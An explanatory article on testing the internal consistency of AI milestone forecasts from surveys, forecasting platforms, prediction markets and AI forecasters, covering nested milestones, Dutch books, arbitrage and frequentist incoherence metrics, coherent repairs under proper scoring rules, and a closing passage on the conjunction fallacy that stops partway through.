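# Checking the internal consistency of AI capability forecasts

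## How forecasts about AI milestones are connected

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often given as probabilities, such as a 40% chance that some milestone arrives by 2030. Many of these probabilities constrain one another, so a reader can check whether they are consistent before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI system will score at least 90% on a certain benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) by the end of 2028 and, in reply to a separate question, a 20% chance that a system will score at least 80% on it by the same date. Any system that scores at least 90% also scores at least 80%, so the second milestone must be at least as likely as the first. The forecaster therefore needs to revise at least one of the two probabilities.

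Milestones like these are nested, meaning that the stricter one cannot happen without the looser one. Forecasts of nested milestones are one kind of forecast family, a set of probabilities that someone gives to questions with logically connected answers. A family is coherent, or consistent, if all its probabilities could come from one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. The pair above is incoherent, so someone who could bet at both probabilities could place a set of bets (a Dutch book) that takes money from the forecaster whatever happens.

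### Where the forecasts come from

Some of the best-known forecasts come from surveys. The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation, and the researchers gave very different dates for the two. A survey records what each person thinks at one moment, usually with no reward for being right.

Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers enter probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Its community prediction is the median of their forecasts, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus stresses that it is not a prediction market, because its users buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for accuracy rankings, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. Its questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that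 can match people across most intellectual work) will arrive are among its most cited, though they do not all define AGI the same way.

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, which users cannot convert to cash. Anyone can open a Manifold market on almost any question, and whoever opens it normally decides how it resolves. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, which makes them public. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) counted 1.24 billion Polymarket trades from more than 3.1 million accounts between November 2022 and September 2026.

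AI systems now make forecasts too, typically by searching the web for evidence on a question, reasoning about it in text and returning a probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as competitive with expert human forecasters. It also notes that users typically ask each question separately, so nothing forces the system's answers to be consistent with each other. Crowds have a similar problem, since different people may answer the questions about 2028 and 2030.

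### Reading a price as a probability

A Yes share on Polymarket pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain ten cents on a share that costs fifty, so they have a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains, in terms of easy money, that a trader will want to buy or sell at any price that doesn't match the probability they believe in. This is why people read a price of 37 cents as a 37% probability.

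The reading is approximate because it assumes, as Fan and colleagues note, that traders are neutral about risk and don't care when they are paid. The second assumption fits AI milestones poorly, since many of them are years away. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a share certain to pay a dollar in four years would be worth only about 82 cents today.

A consistency check also depends on which market price it uses. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, or the last trade if those two are more than ten cents apart. In its market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the page displayed 18% for a valuation between $1.75 and $2 trillion. Buying Yes cost 21 cents and buying No cost 85. Buying No at 85 cents amounts to selling Yes at 15, so the 18% stood for anything between 15% and 21%. Two displayed prices can therefore be a few points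 out of order without offering anyone a profit.

### The families and their rules

The simplest connected forecasts are about the same event with different deadlines. An event that happens before 2029 has also happened before 2030, so the probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Fan and colleagues call a set of such contracts a deadline ladder. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi ladder on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. Its prices rise with the deadline, from 64% before 2029 to 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. On March 28, 2026, however, two prices in the same family fell as the deadline moved later. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed an announcement before April 2028 at 51% and one before July 2028 at 48%. Read as probabilities, these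 prices imply a minus 3% chance of a first announcement between April and June 2028.

The three-point gap may well have been within the spread between buying and selling prices, so it is weak evidence that traders were confused. Such reversals also seem rare, at least where many people trade. In Polymarket's markets on geopolitical conflicts, Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than two cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined (counting each ladder separately). This may not hold for ladders about AI, whose deadlines tend to be further away.

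Thresholds on one benchmark work the same way, as in the pair at the start of this section. For a fixed date, the probability of reaching a required score can only fall or stay the same as that score rises. Yuan and colleagues use an elections example with the same form, in which a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%.

A third family of connections links forecasts about one lab to forecasts about any lab. If OpenAI achieves something, then some company has achieved it, so the probability for "any company" must be at least as high as the probability for any single company. It also can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for every company that might do it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows Kalshi's contract for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 at 44%, below the 71% for any company. If both prices come from the same day, the 27-point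 difference is the probability that some other company makes the announcement and OpenAI does not.

Conjunctions ask whether two things will both happen. Let A be "an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) tops a coding leaderboard in 2027" and B "the US Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027", and suppose a forecaster puts A at 70% and B at 60%. The chance of both cannot exceed 60%, the smaller of the two. There is a floor as well, which people tend to overlook. A fails in 30% of futures and B in 40%, so at most 70% of futures contain a failure and at least 30% contain none. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write the general rule as

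max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If milestone A has a 70% chance and milestone B has a 60% chance, the chance of both is 42% only if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 30% to 60%. Once the forecaster chooses a probability for both, the chance of at least one is also fixed, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If the chance of both is 42%, the chance of at least one is 88%.

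When exactly one of a question's listed options must turn out true, their probabilities have to add up to 100%. Gebele and Matthes (2026) explain in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* that one Yes share in every option pays exactly one dollar in total, so nobody should be able to buy the full set for less. In October 2026, Polymarket had a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month. Google stood at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%, as 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. These add up to about 97%, leaving about 3% for all other companies.

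The rule holds only if the list is complete. Kalshi offered contracts on which of nine companies would have the top coding score on the benchmark LiveBench at the end of 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), all nine pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. A panel of eight experts put the chance of that at 9.5%. This outcome was plausible, since a model from the unlisted firm Abacus.AI ranked fifth at the time. By the panel's estimate, the nine prices should add up to about 90 cents, so a checker who expected a dollar would wrongly flag them as inconsistent.

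Platforms also differ in whether they require the probabilities of competing answers to sum to 100%. On Manifold, the person who creates a multiple-choice market chooses whether its answers must sum to 100% or are independent. Metaculus does not require the community predictions in a group of questions to sum to 100%, even when only one answer can be right. The median forecasts can miss that total even when each forecaster's own probabilities sum to 100%. Suppose three forecasters each give a different one of three labs 60% and the other two 20% each. The median for every lab is then 20%, and the medians sum to 60%.

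Conditional forecasts are the last family, and probably the hardest to keep straight by intuition. Metaculus lets users link two existing questions, a parent and a child, and then forecast the child twice: once on the assumption that the parent resolves Yes, and once on the assumption that it resolves No. When the parent resolves, the branch that did not come about is annulled and nobody receives a score for it. Suppose the parent is "a company announces AGI before 2030", at 40%, and the child is "the US requires licenses for advanced AI before 2031". A forecaster gives the child 50% if the announcement comes and 10% if it does not. The unconditional probability of the child is then settled:

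0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A forecaster who has elsewhere given licensing a 35% probability must change at least one of the four numbers. Even without knowing the 40%, a checker could rule out any licensing forecast above 50% or below 10%, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages.

### What logic forces and what people merely expect

All these rules hold in every possible future, but much of what people believe about the order of AI milestones does not. For example, most people would probably expect AI to solve a benchmark of simple picture puzzles before one of research-level mathematics, which looks harder. But a lab could train its models intensively on mathematics and neglect images, and they would then solve the mathematics benchmark first. A forecaster who gives the mathematics benchmark the higher probability may therefore be mistaken about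 AI, but is not being inconsistent.

A forecaster can tell the two cases apart by trying to describe a future, however unlikely, in which the stricter milestone happens and the looser one does not. If there is such a future, the ordering is an expectation, and someone who bets on it can lose.

Forecasts can be coherent and still look odd. Kalshi's ladder of 64%, 71% and 73% implies that if there is no AGI announcement before 2029, the chance of one during 2029 is 7 in 36, or about 19%. If that year also passes without one, the chance for 2030 drops to 2 in 29, or about 7%. It is hard to see why the chance should fall so sharply in a year. Perhaps traders think that companies that have held back until then will have stopped using the word, or perhaps few people trade the longest contract. The pattern breaks no consistency rule, but it needs an explanation. Yuan and colleagues work only with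 strict relations (opposites, complete lists and nested events) and leave "soft" ones like this to future research.

### Resolution criteria and false alarms

Whether one milestone implies another depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling each question. A question's title is a poor guide to these rules, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. According to Gebele and Matthes, near-identical questions can differ in the source that determines the outcome, the exact cutoff time, and the rules for exceptions and disputes. In their plainest example, which is about weather rather than AI, Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on the day's highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so one should expect the markets' prices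 to differ.

Kalshi's AGI contracts have a gap of the same kind. The rules that Solflare reproduces for "any company" require an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI, and they exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". The much shorter rules shown for the OpenAI contract say that it resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. If OpenAI announced "AGI-level" systems, someone applying the shorter rules loosely might resolve that contract Yes, even though the announcement plainly would not satisfy the longer rules. The chance of this is presumably small, so it could justify pricing the OpenAI contract a point or two above the "any company" contract, but not far above it.

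商傳媒 reports that LiveBench rewrites its questions from time to time so that models cannot memorize the answers. Scoring 90% on this year's version therefore does not imply scoring 80% on next year's. Kalshi settles its contract using the LiveBench table as it stands at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026, and ignores later corrections. A question on another site that used the corrected table could have a different winner.

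Who resolves a question also matters. On Manifold, a market's creator may use their own judgment to resolve it, so two markets with the same wording can resolve in opposite ways. On Metaculus, a question can resolve as Ambiguous or be annulled, so a strict milestone can resolve Yes while the looser one never resolves Yes or No. Before calling two forecasts contradictory, a checker has to read both sets of rules and look for an outcome that would meet the stricter rules but not the looser ones.

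### Why check before the answers are in

People usually judge forecasters by waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts. For many AI milestones, that will take years. Kalshi's ladder runs to the end of 2030, and some of the dates that researchers give in surveys are decades away. The scores will arrive long after people have made the decisions that relied on the forecasts. A forecaster's record on short-term questions helps, but skill at predicting next month's leaderboard may not carry over to predicting the 2030s. People can check consistency as soon as they have the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028 so that people could test AI forecasters years earlier.

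A forecaster can pass every such check and still be badly wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives three successively higher benchmark scores probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%, and another gives them 95%, 94% and 93%. Both are coherent, even though they disagree sharply about AI. Removing contradictions also doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In one of the methods that Yuan and colleagues tried, a language model without special training reconciled the forecasts. This eliminated every violation they measured but made the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) 3.98% worse.

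## How inconsistency is defined and measured

The forecaster at the start of the previous section gave a 30% chance to a benchmark score of at least 90% and a 20% chance to a score of at least 80%. Suppose this forecaster agrees to trade shares that pay one dollar if correct, priced at these probabilities. A Yes share in the looser milestone costs 20 cents, and a No share in the stricter one costs 70 cents. A bettor who buys one of each spends 90 cents and faces three possible outcomes.

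| Best score by the deadline | Yes on the looser pays | No on the stricter pays | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |
| At least 80% but below 90% | $1 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Below 80% | $0 | $1 | $0.10 |

A system cannot reach 90% without also reaching 80%, so at least one of the two shares must pay out. The bettor therefore makes at least ten cents without needing to know anything about AI.

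The trade no longer guarantees a profit if the forecaster swaps the two probabilities. With the stricter milestone at 20% and the looser one at 30%, the same two shares cost $1.10 and lose ten cents in two of the three cases. The opposite pair (No on the looser milestone, Yes on the stricter one) costs 90 cents but pays nothing if the best score falls between 80% and 90%.

### De Finetti's theorem

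Bruno de Finetti proved that the same holds for every finite family of forecasts. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem, probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

Half of the proof is short. If the probabilities are coherent, they all come from one distribution, and every bet at the stated odds has an average profit of zero under that distribution. A bet that made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero, so no such bet exists.

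The other half can be shown geometrically. Each pair of forecasts is a point on a graph, with the probability of the stricter milestone on the horizontal axis and that of the looser one on the vertical. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Any probability distribution over the outcomes is a weighted average of these points, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.30, 0.20) lies just outside, below the triangle's longest side. A straight line can always separate a triangle from a point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to that line gives the bettor's stakes. Here, moving in that direction raises the looser probability and lowers the stricter one by equal amounts, which corresponds to the bet in the table. With more questions, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid and the line becomes a flat surface, but the argument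 is the same.

The theorem matters because the absence of a Dutch book means the forecaster has satisfied all the rules that probability theory imposes on those questions. As Andrews points out, no further test of the same answers could then reveal an inconsistency. Checking the answers against a list of rules could miss an inconsistency if the list omits the rule that the forecaster broke.

### Finding the best bet in any family

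For a pair of nested milestones, anyone can find the winning bet by looking. Larger families need a procedure. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use one that starts with a list of the possible outcomes, described finely enough to settle every question in the family. The next step is a table with a row for each event and a column for each outcome, containing a 1 where the event happens in that outcome and a 0 where it doesn't. For the two milestones, the table looks like this:

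| | 90% or more | 80% to 90% | Below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter milestone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Looser milestone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bettor then chooses a stake for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, bᵢ for the stake on it, and Mᵢⱼ for the table's entry for event i in outcome j. In outcome j the bettor's profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The bettor wants the stakes whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Doubling every stake would double the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar cap the total size of the stakes at 1. Their measure of incoherence, the arbitrage profit, is

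max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves routinely. In the example, the best stakes are one half on the looser milestone and one half against the stricter. The profit is 0.05 if both milestones happen, 0.55 if only the looser does, and 0.05 if neither does, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. (The ten cents in the first table came from two full one-dollar stakes.)

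A bettor with a total stake of 1 can guarantee a profit of at most 0.05. If the true probability of each milestone were 25%, which is a coherent forecast, each stated probability would be wrong by 0.05. The bettor could then make at most 0.05 on average, and no bet can guarantee more than it would make on average.

The same reasoning applies to every coherent forecast, so the profit cannot exceed the distance to the nearest one, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit always equals this distance. An arbitrage profit of 0.05 therefore also means that the forecaster must change at least one probability by at least five percentage points to become coherent, but need not change any by more than that.

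When a contradiction involves more questions, each forecast can change less to correct it. One language model that Andrews and Sarkar tested gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two adjacent ranges of a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the combined figure. A bettor has to trade three contracts to exploit this gap, so the profit per unit of stake is a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011.

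The measure depends on which questions the forecaster answers. Adding a question can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. A survey with two questions about AGI may therefore look more coherent than a platform with twenty, only because its forecasters had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Two forecasters can be compared fairly only if both answer the same questions.

### The arbitrage metric and its ten checks

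Paleka and colleagues instead keep the bettor's profit finite by letting the prices move. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A bettor who moves a price from p₀ to p earns ln(p) − ln(p₀) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee across all the questions in a check.

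For the two milestones at 30% and 20%, the trader does best by moving both prices to the same value p. The total profit is then

- ln(p/0.30) + ln(p/0.20) if both milestones happen, and
- ln((1 − p)/0.70) + ln((1 − p)/0.80) if neither does.

Raising p increases the profit if both happen and reduces it if neither does, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That is at p ≈ 0.247, where both come to about 0.0135. If only the looser milestone happens, the trader makes 0.283. Two probabilities p and q that ought to be equal give the general formula

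−2 ln( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ),

and it also covers nested milestones whenever the stricter has the higher probability.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The pair at 30% and 20% fails. A pair at 30% and 22% passes, with a metric of 0.0084, even though the forecaster has the two milestones the wrong way round by eight points.

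They apply the metric to ten kinds of check, which include most of the rules in the previous section.

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B are the same event in different words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
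| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Nested milestones come under Consequence. The checks with "if" use conditional questions, on which the trader makes nothing if the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to a company announcing AGI before 2030, 50% to the US licensing advanced AI if that happens, and 30% to both. The first two numbers imply 20% for both, so the forecaster has in effect given the same event probabilities of 20% and 30%. The metric is 0.0135, the same as for the two milestones. The trader moves the three prices to about 43.5%, 56.7% and 24.7%.

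### Why errors near 0 and 1 count for more

Suppose a forecaster gives the stricter milestone 11% and the looser one 1%. The gap is still ten points, and arbitrage profit, the measure Andrews and Sarkar use, is still 0.05. But the metric of Paleka and colleagues rises to 0.057, more than four times its value at 30% and 20%, because its logarithm makes the trader's earnings depend on the ratio between the new price and the old. Moving the looser milestone's price from 1% to 3.4% more than triples that price.

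Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give an approximation for an event and its opposite that makes the pattern plain. Rewritten for two nested milestones in the wrong order, it is

metric ≈ gap² / (4m(1 − m)),

where m is the midpoint of the two probabilities. The denominator is largest at m = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so the same gap counts for more at the extremes. For 30% and 20% the approximation gives 0.0133. It is less accurate at 11% and 1%, where it gives 0.044.

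There is a good case for this weighting. A person who thinks a disaster has an 11% chance should spend far more on preventing it than one who thinks it has a 1% chance, whereas people who put the chance at 40% and 50% would make similar decisions. But people often use "1%" loosely to mean "very unlikely", and a measure that depends on ratios is very sensitive to that imprecision.

The approximation also shows that, for small gaps, the metric shrinks with the square of the gap, so minor inconsistencies have almost no effect on it, while the arbitrage profit of Andrews and Sarkar shrinks only in proportion to the gap.

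### Allowing for noise

No forecaster is perfectly self-consistent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on another, which is no reason to discard the model. Their frequentist metric tests whether a discrepancy is larger than noise would explain.

They imagine a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports the fraction of runs in which each event happens. Even with a perfect simulator, these fractions would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The metric divides the gap by a quantity that reflects this variation. For nested milestones in the wrong order it is

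(p − q) / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. For 30% and 20% it comes to 0.164. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400 and flag gaps of more than 2.58 standard deviations, which puts the threshold at 0.129. The example is about 3.3 standard deviations out, so it fails this test too.

| Stricter and looser | Arbitrage profit (Andrews and Sarkar) | Arbitrage metric (Paleka and colleagues) | Frequentist metric |
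|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 0.05 | 0.0135 | 0.164 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.143 |
| 11% and 1% | 0.05 | 0.0571 | 0.303 |
| 30% and 28% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.031 |

For a pair of questions whose probabilities are not extreme, the arbitrage metric is roughly half the square of the frequentist metric. The match is close for the pair with a frequentist metric of 0.164, where half the square is 0.0135, and about as close for the pairs at 50% and 40% and at 30% and 28%. It is poorer at 11% and 1%, where half the square of 0.303 is 0.046 but the arbitrage metric is 0.057. The two thresholds are not quite equivalent, since the pair at 30% and 22% passes the arbitrage test but narrowly fails the frequentist one.

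The main advantages of the frequentist metric are that it is easier to compute and interpret. It has a short formula for all ten checks, whereas Paleka and colleagues can compute the arbitrage metric only numerically for most of them. It also expresses an inconsistency as a number of standard deviations, which many readers will find easier to judge than a profit. But they assumed 400 runs in order to make the two tests about equally strict, and did not estimate how noisy any real forecaster is. Someone who answers two survey questions without much thought may well be much noisier than they assumed.

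### A repair that cannot make the total worse

A forecaster has a reason to fix a contradiction even if nobody offers a bet. Replacing 30% and 20% with the nearest coherent forecast, 25% for both, reduces the total squared error over the two questions in every logically possible outcome. This replacement is called projection.

| What happens | Total error at 30% and 20% | Total error at 25% and 25% | Improvement |
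|---|---|---|---|
| Both milestones | 1.130 | 1.125 | 0.005 |
| Only the looser | 0.730 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| Neither | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 |

If both milestones happen, for example, the original error is (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.20)² = 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. The repaired forecast has a lower error in every row, so the forecaster can be sure it is an improvement before knowing the outcome.

Each corner of the triangle is a possible outcome, and the total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that comes true. The shortest line from the forecast (0.30, 0.20) to the triangle meets its long side at a right angle, at (0.25, 0.25). All three corners lie on or beyond that side, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving the forecast to (0.25, 0.25) reduces its squared distance to every corner by at least the squared length of the move, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

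Some repairs lack this guarantee. A forecaster who raises the looser milestone's probability to 30% to match the stricter one becomes coherent, but if neither milestone happens, the total error rises from 0.13 to 0.18. If the forecaster gives both milestones the same probability, only values between about 24.8% and 25.5% guarantee an improvement.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a better total score in every possible outcome, and that no coherent forecast has such a rival. De Finetti had shown this for squared error. The paper extends it to any continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. In the paper's example, a person thinks an event is 60% likely. Under squared error,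 this person expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%, so the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, it would be 0.48 on average for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so the person would do better to exaggerate. The guarantee also fails for the two milestones under this improper rule, because forecasts of 30% and 20% have the same total error as 25% and 25% if both milestones happen, and also if neither does.

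The best repair depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, it sets both milestones to about 24.7%, the value to which the trader moved the prices in the arbitrage metric. The two values match because the trader's profit is the difference between two logarithmic scores. The 0.0135 is therefore also the smallest improvement the repair could make to the forecaster's total logarithmic score. More generally, Hess and Levine explain that when incoherence is measured by the distance associated with a scoring rule, the repair improves the score by at least that distance in every outcome.

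Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual questions. Later proofs use much weaker assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reviews and extends these proofs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the total for the family, not each question in it. If both milestones happen, lowering the stricter one from 30% to 25% raises its squared error from 0.49 to about 0.56. The total improves only because the looser forecast's error falls by slightly more. Someone who cares only about the stricter milestone, perhaps because a policy depends on it, has no assurance that the repair will help.

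The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. In the example it is 0.005, on a total error of 1.13 if both milestones happen.

More seriously, the guarantee holds only if the assumed logical relationship between the questions is correct. Suppose the two questions have different resolution criteria, and the stricter one, forecast at 30%, resolves Yes while the looser one, forecast at 20%, resolves No. The repair then increases the total squared error from 0.53 to 0.625. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves that, on average, projection improves the score if the true probabilities obey the assumed rules and can worsen it if they do not. In Kotawala's data, the gain was only borderline for questions of the form "A or B", apparently because a few of them had resolved in ways that broke the rule.

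### Does it matter if nobody bets?

An obvious objection to the Dutch book argument is that hardly any forecasters, including researchers who answer surveys, offer to trade at their stated probabilities. If a bettor did propose a pair of trades that together guaranteed a loss, a sensible person would notice and refuse one of them. Betting odds can also differ from beliefs for good reasons. A dollar might be worth much more or much less to someone after AGI arrives, so even a careful person's odds on AGI might not match their actual probability.

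Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are. Nobody can trade against these forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar do not claim that incoherent forecasters will lose money. The objection would be fair against that claim. On actual markets, fees and spreads limit how much profit traders can collect.

The scoring argument is a better answer because it requires no bettor and no money. An incoherent forecast has a worse total score than its coherent repair in every possible outcome, which is a defect for anyone who wants accurate probabilities. The argument also covers cases where betting makes little sense, such as a crowd's median, which is nobody's personal belief. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) reports a proof that, for a large class of proper scoring rules, the scoring definition of coherence is equivalent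 to the betting one. Someone who rejects the betting argument can therefore keep the definition of coherence and all the rules that follow from it.

The forecaster could also reply that the probabilities were never meant to be exact. Someone might buy shares in an event at 25 cents, sell them at 35 cents, and decline to trade in between. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result about such ranges: a bettor can guarantee a profit only if no coherent set of probabilities fits inside all of them. Suppose the forecaster's range is 25% to 35% for the stricter milestone and 15% to 27% for the looser one. The midpoints, 30% and 21%, are in the wrong order, but 26% for both milestones fits inside both ranges, so there is no Dutch book. This defence works only for forecasters whose ranges really are that wide, and few surveys collect ranges.

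### Degrees of incoherence

De Finetti's theorem sorts forecasts into coherent and incoherent. Almost everyone's forecasts are incoherent, so measuring how incoherent they are is more useful in practice. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) proposed two indices based on betting: the highest rate at which a bettor can make an incoherent bookmaker lose, and the highest rate at which the bettor can profit.

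The rate of guaranteed profit depends on the denominator. The bettor in the first table is guaranteed a profit of ten cents, which is 5% of the two one-dollar stakes together, 10% of either stake alone, and about 11% of the 90 cents the bettor spends.

The measures differ more when a forecaster makes several mistakes. Suppose one forecaster has a single reversed pair at 30% and 20%, and another has ten such pairs about unrelated benchmarks. If the total stake is capped at 1, as in the measure of Andrews and Sarkar, the bettor makes 0.05 against either forecaster, because spreading the money over ten equally good bets earns no more than putting it all on one. Capping each stake separately would give 0.10 for the forecaster with one reversed pair and 1.00 for the other. The metric of Paleka and colleagues also adds up across pairs, giving 0.0135 and 0.135. A cap on the total stake works for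 finding a forecaster's worst contradiction, but the result is a poor guide to how many contradictions there are.

A graded measure of incoherence is useful only if being less incoherent is better in some way. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, including moving part of the way towards the nearest coherent forecast. A forecaster who goes from 30% and 20% to 28% and 22% is still incoherent, but the total squared error is lower in all three outcomes (if both milestones happen, it falls from 1.130 to 1.127). People who can't remove every contradiction can therefore still become more accurate by reducing the ones they find. Staffel has a related result, that some small move towards coherence is certain both to raise accuracy and to reduce exposure to Dutch books. Konek discusses it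 in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* and argues that Staffel's case for why this makes beliefs better needs a small correction.

One forecaster can be less incoherent than another and still be less accurate. If neither milestone happens, a forecaster who gave them probabilities of 60% and 58% has a total squared error of about 0.70, while one who gave them 30% and 20% has a total of 0.13.

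### Checking large families

Andrews notes that standard methods solve the linear program in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and events, but the number of outcomes can be very large. A ladder of 20 deadlines for one milestone has only 21 outcomes, since the milestone is reached either in one of 20 periods or in none of them. Five labs with six deadlines each have 7⁵ = 16,807, because each lab has seven possibilities. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. Deciding whether a large family is coherent is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

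Small groups are much easier to check. Dragonevskiy points out that checking every group up to a fixed size takes only polynomial time, and that the worst violation found can only stay the same or grow as that size increases. Any violation found in a small group is real, but checking only small groups can miss others. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three labs a 40% chance of being the first to announce AGI. Any two of these chances add up to 80%, so a checker who looks only at pairs finds nothing wrong. But all three add up to 120%, so a bettor who sells one Yes share in each lab at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

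Repairing small groups of forecasts is also safe, provided the logic is right. Dragonevskiy shows that projecting a forecast onto only some of the coherence rules still lowers the total squared error in every outcome, even when the repair creates a new contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a score of at least 80%, 30% to at least 90%, and 28% to at least 95%. Repairing the first two probabilities lowers the total error, even though it puts both at 25%, below the 28% for the third. Repairing the last two then puts them at 26.5% and lowers the error again. If the forecaster keeps alternating between the two repairs, all three probabilities approach 26%, which is the nearest coherent forecast for all three.

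## Laboratory experiments on why people give inconsistent probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The suspension is part of both outcomes, so adding an invasion cannot make the outcome likelier. But the average estimate was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. (These are geometric means, which a few high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

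Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so the contradiction is between the two groups' averages rather than within any one person's answers. The forecasters made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, giving a 0.22% probability to a 30% drop in US consumption and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

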